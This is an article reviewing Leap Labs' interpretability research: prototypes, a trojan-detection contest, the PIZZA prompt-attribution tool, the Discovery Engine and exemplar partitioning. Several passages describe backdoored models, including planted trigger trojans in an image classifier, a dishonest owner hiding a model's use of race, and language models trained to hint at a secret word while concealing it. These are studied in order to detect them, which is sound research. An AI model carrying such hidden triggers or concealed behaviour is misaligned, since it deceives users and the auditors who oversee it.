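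Tagade and Rumbelow replied that test sets have the same limitation, because two models can behave identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. They recommended prototypes as a complement to testing, not as a "magic bullet". The reply is fair but leaves out one advantage of test sets. If the test examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, statistics can bound how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy. There is no such bound on how misleading a prototype can be. But neither method guarantees anything about inputs unlike those in the test set, which are the ones Rumbelow hoped to learn about.

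Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a model, not to confirm conclusions about it. The gown study followed that advice by using the prototype to form a hypothesis and new photographs to test it. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged they had no answer to deliberately deceptive circuits, which matters mainly for audits.

### A contest with known answers

Stephen Casper, who had questioned Leap Labs' aims at its launch, helped organise an outside test of the method. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) had observed in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. The researchers planted trojans in an image classifier, so that particular triggers would cause wrong outputs. Because they knew the triggers, they could mark an explanation right or wrong. Casper, Yun and colleagues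 (2024) built a contest around this network and report on it in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*.

Twelve of the trojans were public. A smiley emoji pasted onto any picture made the network classify it as "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a real fork in the picture made it choose "cicada" 31% of the time. Other trojans were triggered by a style, such as a wood-grain texture. Each team supplied ten images or captions per trojan, and 100 people tried to use them to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best method before the contest had reached 49%. A team led by Yun set a new record. The organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists Leap's entry fourth of four.

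The contest also asked teams to find four secret trojans by any means, which is closer to real debugging because nobody supplies a list of options. Tagade and Rumbelow correctly named a spoon, a carrot and a chair, but guessed a Christmas tree where the answer was a potted plant. Two other teams named all four, both using methods that compared the faulty network with a clean one. This comparison is a great help when someone has planted a fault. Leap's method did not need a clean copy, which a developer may not have if the model picked up its fault in ordinary training.

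Leap's team found that maximising a class score tended to hide trojans. The easiest way to raise the "cicada" score is to draw a cicada, so the fork that triggers the trojan tends not to show up. They switched to an objective that left more room for subtle features and rewarded variety among the prototypes, but strong natural features still tended to dominate. They wrote in the contest report that this may make prototypes hard to use for detecting trojans at scale.

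The same difficulty probably applies to faults that nobody planted. A prototype shows what a class has most in common, but many bugs are rare. The face in the gown prototype appeared because similar faces were common in the training pictures. Prototypes therefore look better suited to finding a widespread bias than an unusual failure. Other methods had blind spots too, and Casper and colleagues concluded that style trojans remained hard to find. They also described trojans as only a basic sanity check, since natural bugs may not resemble them.

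### PIZZA: which words caused the answer?

In August 2024 Leap Labs released PIZZA, a free software library that attributes a chatbot's answer to the words in the prompt. PIZZA perturbs the prompt, removing or replacing parts of it, and measures how much the answer's probability or meaning changes. This avoids relying on the chatbot's own explanation, which might have little to do with the real cause. The method works even on closed models such as GPT-4, although Leap Labs had to use GPT-2's way of dividing text into tokens as a stand-in.

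Leap Laboratories' announcement, *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, demonstrates the tool on a puzzle. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the prompt asks for one word on what he thinks is in the box. GPT-3.5 got it wrong. The team noticed high scores on the instruction to answer in one word, changed it, and got a better answer. But the scores don't clearly support this diagnosis. "Apple" had the highest score, 0.36, compared with 0.31 for "word" and 0.09 for each piece of "pencils". Someone could just as easily conclude that the model had focused on the apple and ignored the label. The evidence that the instruction mattered came from changing it, which a user could have done without the tool.

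Every perturbation means another paid query, so PIZZA can use hierarchical perturbation from Rumbelow's doctoral work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has 64 words and only one affects the answer. Testing each word separately takes 64 queries. The hierarchical method first removes blocks of 16 words, one block at a time, and finds that the answer's probability falls by 0.01, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.02. Its threshold is halfway between the smallest and largest fall:

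$$\frac{0.01 + 0.60}{2} = 0.305$$

Only the second block passes, so the method discards the other 48 words after four queries. It splits the remaining block into two blocks of eight and tests both, then continues with blocks of four, two and one. The total is $4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12$ queries.

The real method needs some extra queries because its blocks overlap, so that it doesn't miss a phrase that crosses a boundary. The saving also depends on most words being unimportant. If all 64 mattered equally, the method would discard nothing and need $4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 124$ queries, almost twice as many as the simple approach. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses similar pruning and takes another shortcut by using a small model, which it finds can closely approximate the scores of a much larger one from the same family.

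Leap Laboratories hoped that unusual attribution patterns might reveal hallucination, deception or messages hidden in ordinary text. It proposed these ideas for future research and had not tested them.

### Debugging current models, 2025 and 2026

The problem Rumbelow described in 2022 remains. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (2025) calls the methods for judging explanations "pre-paradigmatic", meaning researchers still lack an agreed theory of what makes an explanation faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2026) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that seemed to detect thought in a dead fish. It warns that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These methods include attribution and sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking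 a language model's internal activity into readable parts. A developer who uses such a method to look for a bug may therefore find convincing evidence of one that doesn't exist.

Researchers have made some progress on checking explanations without a known correct answer to compare them with. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers models that make the same predictions for different reasons. A dishonest owner can exploit this to hide a model's use of a protected attribute such as race. The paper's proposed check detected this deception in all of its tests. In a later comment, Rumbelow wrote that there is still no real ground truth for models of any reasonable size. She now thinks good tests are typically causal. For example, to test an explanation in which some internal activity represents a concept, a researcher can alter that activity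 and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Anthropic's exercise with planted faults is more direct evidence about current language models, and a stronger result, than naming a carrot in an image classifier. But the teams knew there was a fault to find, while a developer about to release a model doesn't know whether there is one.

Goodfire's *Large Language Models* promises customers that they can predict how a model will fail before they deploy it, which is close to what Leap Labs offered for image classifiers in 2023. Practice seems to lag well behind. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that people often generate and then discard them without acting on them. Leap Labs had already moved on by 2024, when it released PIZZA and described its work as using interpretability to speed up scientific discovery.

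## Extracting new knowledge from models, 2024 to 2026

Rumbelow does not seem to have explained publicly why Leap Labs turned its side project into its main business. Live Forever Club's biography gives scientific discovery as the reason she and Patel founded the company, but the 2023 announcement listed it as one of five aims. In a 2025 post on AI and science, she wrote that for her the real promise of AI is "massively accelerated scientific discovery", and that she wants far better medicine and much longer lives from it. There was probably a commercial reason too. In a startup contest entry published by The AI Conference, Leap Labs argued that research teams lose trillions on failed experiments because they can't fully explore their data. The company also reported two discoveries, eleven collaborations and negotiations over a first industry pilot.

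### The argument for discovery

In a 2025 post, Rumbelow separates two uses of scientific models, automation and discovery. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, which people could already work out through slow and expensive experiments. It is valuable because it automates this work, and nobody needs to know how it makes its predictions. But when a model outperforms the experts, it may be relying on a pattern they have never noticed, and interpretability could put that pattern into a form they can read. Scientists mostly test hypotheses they have already thought of, while a model trained on a whole dataset isn't limited to one question.

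High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has found something new, since it may just be more consistent than the experts.

When Casper doubted in 2023 that there were many real examples of extracting new knowledge from models, Rumbelow sent him three links. One led to her own immune cell paper and another to a 2021 article in *Scientific Reports*. The third and most convincing led to work by Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, who had trained a network to predict one property of mathematical knots, the signature, from measurements of their geometry. Attribution indicated that three of the measurements mattered most, and mathematicians used this to guess a formula. The formula held in several large datasets, but the mathematicians then constructed counterexamples. They later found a corrected version and proved it.

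A later case comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and kept those that another AI system could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new puzzles. The evidence is thin, with only four players and no control group, but this is the right kind of test because it checks whether experts can do something after the explanation that they couldn't do before.

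### How the Discovery Engine works

The Discovery Engine is Leap Labs' product for doing this routinely. It takes a table with a row for each sample and a column for each feature, and looks for whatever predicts a chosen outcome.

The engine first cleans the data by filling in missing values, removing duplicates and outliers, and putting the measurements on a common scale. It then trains many models, from simple linear ones to decision trees and neural networks, and keeps the one that does best on data held back from training. It trains every model from scratch because a pretrained model might bring in patterns from its earlier training, which a scientist could mistake for facts about the new dataset.

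Next, the engine extracts patterns from the winning model. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) defines a pattern as a set of conditions on some features that implies something interesting about the outcome, such as a higher average. *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization* (Faizi, Mehta and colleagues), which used the engine to study plant roots, lists some of its methods, including feature importance, prototypes like those in Leap Labs' debugging work, and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are the smallest changes to an input that would switch the model's answer.

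The engine then checks each pattern against the original data. If the data support the pattern statistically, it is a "discovery". If the model has extrapolated beyond the data, the pattern is a "hypothesis" for someone to test. According to Foxabbott and colleagues, a language model is used only after this check, to relate the patterns to published research. Faizi and colleagues say it also helps to group and rank the patterns before the check.

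This check means that discovery can tolerate inaccurate explanations better than debugging can. An explanation that misdescribes a model is useless for repairing it, but may still point to a real pattern in the data.

Leap Labs promises a full exploration of the possible insights, "free of bias and assumptions", in its white paper *The Discovery Engine* (2025). Rumbelow is more careful in her post, where she writes that each architecture has its own biases, that people introduce others when they collect the data, and that the method depends entirely on the data's quality.

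### A worked example: hepatitis C

The benchmark includes a set of blood tests from people with and without hepatitis C. The engine found that infection was especially likely when AST, a liver enzyme, was in the top 20% of the sample and ALP, another enzyme, was between 50 and 66 units per litre. On its own, ALP in that range was associated with a lower risk. Earlier research had linked ALP to the infection only at levels above 120, so Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that the two enzymes may interact in an unknown way.

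Invented numbers show what such an interaction looks like:

| Group | Patients | With hepatitis C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| ALP 50–66 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| AST in top 20% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Both | 20 | 14 | 70% |

A method that gives ALP a single score would report that a value of 50 to 66 lowers the risk, and would miss the reversal in the last row. To check that the last row isn't a fluke, the engine compares it with everyone, using a statistic $z$ that measures how far the group's rate lies from the overall rate, relative to the variation expected by chance:

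$$z \approx \frac{0.70 - 0.12}{\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88 / 20}} \approx 8$$

A value of 8 all but rules out chance. But high AST already raises the risk to 45%, so almost any group of patients with high AST would pass this test. Testing whether ALP adds anything requires comparing the 20 patients with the other 180 who have high AST, of whom 76 are infected. That gives a $z$ of only about 2.4, which chance alone would produce about 1% of the time. The benchmark's p-values all come from the first kind of test, so they don't establish the interaction that makes the pattern interesting.

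### The June 2025 benchmark

Foxabbott and colleagues ran the engine on five datasets from published papers and compared its predictions with those of the original models. RMSE measures typical error, so lower is better, and $R^2$ is the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. The climate and ozone rows are averages over several outcomes.

| Dataset | Measure | Published model | Engine | Engine's model |
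|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 | XGBoost (trees) |
| Concrete strength | RMSE | 3.26 | 0.28 | Neural network |
| Climate beliefs | $R^2$ | 0.468 | 0.485 | Random forest (trees) |
| Ozone | $R^2$ | 0.535 | 0.653 | Neural networks |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 | Random forest (trees) |

The engine did clearly better on ozone, with better scores on 14 of 15 outcomes. On hearing loss, it tied on accuracy but did worse on AUC, another standard measure (0.895 against 0.947). On climate beliefs, it won two outcomes and narrowly lost two. For one of those four, willingness to share information on social media, the team seems to have listed an accuracy score as an $R^2$, so the average for that row doesn't mean much.

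The engine may not have beaten the published model at predicting concrete strength, although its error looks much lower. The published error is 3.26 megapascals, while the engine's is given as 0.28 with no unit. If the engine rescaled the strengths to have a standard deviation of 1, as it does with continuous features, its error would be 0.28 standard deviations. It would then beat the published model only if the standard deviation of the original strengths were below about 11.6 megapascals (3.26 divided by 0.28).

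On three of the five datasets, the engine chose a model built from decision trees, although Leap Labs bases its pitch on the idea that deep neural networks find patterns people miss. Scientists have used tree-based models for years, including in the original papers on hepatitis and hearing loss. A better score also does not show that a pattern is new. For hearing loss, the engine mainly recovered the known associations with age, blood lead and vitamin E.

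### Roots and sea winds

The company's two best-known discoveries are in plant biology and meteorology. In the contest entry, Leap Labs claimed to have found a combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures", which it called crucial for crop yields.

The underlying study by Faizi and colleagues, a preprint from July 2025, is about *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists use as a model plant. A root system has to carry water and nutrients over short paths, but also has to avoid growing more root than it needs. The team scored each plant by the value of $\alpha$ for which its roots came closest to minimising

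$$\alpha \times (\text{total root length}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{travel distance})$$

so a plant near 0 favours transport and a plant near 1 saves on growth. They had measurements from more than 10,000 plants. The engine's chosen model, a neural network with fewer than 7,000 adjustable numbers, pointed to three main influences: the plant's age, a double mutation called *hy5;chl1-5*, and manganese. Plants that started without manganese and later received plenty had especially low values of $\alpha$.

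Faizi and colleagues report the mutation and the manganese as separate factors. They say they varied manganese only for ordinary plants and a different mutant, so the data could hardly show how manganese acts together with *hy5;chl1-5*. A lower $\alpha$ also means a different balance, which does not necessarily make the root better. To follow up the manganese finding, the team tested two mutants that lack manganese transporters and was surprised to see no difference from ordinary plants. Manganese in the soil or growth medium may well have an effect, but the mechanism is unknown, and nobody outside the collaboration seems to have repeated the result.

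The engine was also fast. Leap Labs reported that it took less than an hour, while its collaborators would typically have spent months scrolling through Excel. An ecologist who read this was shocked, because statistical software and random forests had been increasingly used in ecology, a neighbouring field, for a decade. A fairer comparison would be with a competent data analyst.

In meteorology, Leap Labs claimed "strong evidence disproving a foundational assumption of the field". The assumption is that wind gets faster with height near the surface. It comes from Monin–Obukhov similarity theory, which dates from 1954 and underlies most estimates of how the sea and air exchange heat and momentum. In *Explaining Surface Layer Theory Departures in Marine Flux Profiles with Data-Driven Discovery* (2025), Foxabbott, Mckee-Reid and colleagues analysed 81,036 readings from buoys that measured wind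 at about 3 and 5 metres above the water. The wind was slower at the higher point in 19.8% of the readings. Within 3 kilometres of the coast, the share was 26.8% when the wind blew from the land and 16.8% when it blew from the sea.

These numbers are useful, and two of the paper's authors work at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, but "disproving" is much too strong. Foxabbott and colleagues cite earlier studies in which wind speed fell with height, and they match each of the engine's three explanations to a mechanism already in the literature. The field campaign that supplied the data was meant to help develop a replacement for the theory offshore. The engine's main finding also depended on two features the researchers had built by hand, distance to land and whether the wind came from land, so someone already suspected that these mattered.

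Other researchers have since taken measurements from a coastal tower, higher above the water, and found that the theory's assumptions failed about 60% of the time. This supports the claim that the theory often fails near coasts, but it doesn't test the engine's specific patterns. Summify's summary of Rumbelow's interview mentions a third discovery, new markers that identify which immune cells react to tumours, but gives too little detail to assess it.

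### Causes and false positives

One commenter on Rumbelow's 2025 post argued that this kind of discovery assumes that the explanation matches the model and that the model matches the process that produced the data. The commenter thought the first assumption was almost certainly false. They thought the second was probably false because models often fail on unfamiliar data, which a model that had learned the real causes should handle.

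Checking each pattern against the data does much to answer the first point but nothing to answer the second. People who get plenty of vitamin E hear better on average, but they may also be richer, eat better in general or work in quieter places, and more vitamin E might not improve anyone's hearing. The engine would report the same pattern whether or not vitamin E helped. This hardly matters for diagnosis, because a blood test can be useful even if what it measures doesn't cause the disease, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding which crop to breed or which supplement to sell.

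Another reader asked how Leap Labs decides that a pattern is statistically significant. The difficulty is the size of the search. A dataset with 20 features, each divided into ten bands, offers

$$\binom{20}{2} \times 10 \times 10 = 19{,}000$$

ways to combine a band of one feature with a band of another. If none had any connection with the outcome, about 170 would still reach the $z$ of 2.4 from the hepatitis example. The engine doesn't try every combination, but the model that guides it has already searched the same data, so testing a pattern there flatters it. Foxabbott and colleagues describe no correction for this in the benchmark.

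Some patterns would survive any correction. For winds near the shore, the reported probability of a chance result is about $10^{-130}$. That is too low, because the test treats readings taken ten minutes apart on the same buoy as independent, but the association is probably real.

The first critic suggested that Leap Labs run the engine on artificial data whose causes are known, or add a fake feature that correlates with the outcome but can't have caused it, and see whether the engine reports it. Both suggestions resemble Rumbelow's 2022 proposal to test interpretability methods where the right answer is known. Rumbelow does not seem to have replied to either critic.

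### Should language models do the science?

In her post, she was more critical of the main alternative, systems in which language models read papers, propose hypotheses and write up results. Many published findings don't replicate, and a language model trained on them will repeat their mistakes. It may also add its own, which are hard to catch at the frontier of a field, where few people know the truth. She feared a flood of "extremely plausible but not-quite-true papers". In the later interview, according to Summify, she said language models alone tend to hallucinate when given raw scientific data, but do much better with a tool like the Discovery Engine.

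Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues presented Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, in November 2025. It is a good test of this worry because it analyses datasets as well as reading papers. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. Statements that came directly from data analysis were accurate more often (about 86%) than those that interpreted the results (about 58%). So Rumbelow was right to worry about plausible mistakes, but too pessimistic about what language models can do with data when they can write and run their own code.

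Mathematics provides stronger evidence against Rumbelow's claim that language models only know what people have published. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whatever the model's training data contained. Her warning still applies to the sciences that Leap Labs serves, where a claim about manganese, for example, can't be checked that way.

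### Exemplar Partitioning

In 2026 Rumbelow returned to language models with a LessWrong post and a paper about their internal activity. The paper, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes an alternative to sparse autoencoders that needs less compute. For each token it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a fixed number of directions and rebuilds every activation as a sum of a few of them. This assumes that the model's concepts are directions that add together, and Rumbelow wanted to see how much she could do without that assumption.

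Her method sorts activations into regions. It subtracts a typical activation from each one and compares only the directions of the results. The first activation becomes an "exemplar". Each later one joins the region of the nearest exemplar if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The regions therefore depend on the order in which activations arrive. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the limit is 20 degrees and activations arrive at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. The second joins the first, but the third is too far away and starts its own region. If the one at 15 degrees had arrived first, both of the others would have joined it, leaving one region instead of two. Rumbelow acknowledges this and offers a statistic for identifying the regions most affected.

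Her method scored 0.937 on AxBench, which tests whether a method can tell texts that contain a given concept from texts that don't. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best sparse autoencoder method scored 0.911 and needed roughly a thousand times as much text to build. But AxBench supplies the concepts and labelled examples of each, so it doesn't measure whether a method can find concepts nobody has named. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that the promise of sparse autoencoders lies in finding such concepts, for instance ones that predict health outcomes.

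Rumbelow wants them for the same reason. She wrote in a comment that if researchers train a detector for "harmfulness" on the kinds of harm they can think of, it may work well in every test and miss a kind they never imagined. She makes the same argument against hypothesis-driven science. The paper names AI safety and scientific discovery as applications, and her post suggests using the method to flag unusual inputs and to find what further training has changed in a model.

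This method is model-specific by her 2022 definition because it needs the model's internal state. But each exemplar comes from a real piece of text, so researchers can run the same text through models with different architectures and compare the regions. This is close to what one of her critics asked for in 2022, a method that examines a model's internals but can also be applied to other models.

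In an experiment on hidden behaviour, Rumbelow took 21 versions of a Google language model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and looked for regions that the original model's activations never entered. She then listed the words closest to each new region. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four for at least one region, and in 12 it came first. She found the regions without using the secret word but used it to recognise the right one, so an auditor who didn't know the word would still have to work out which region mattered.
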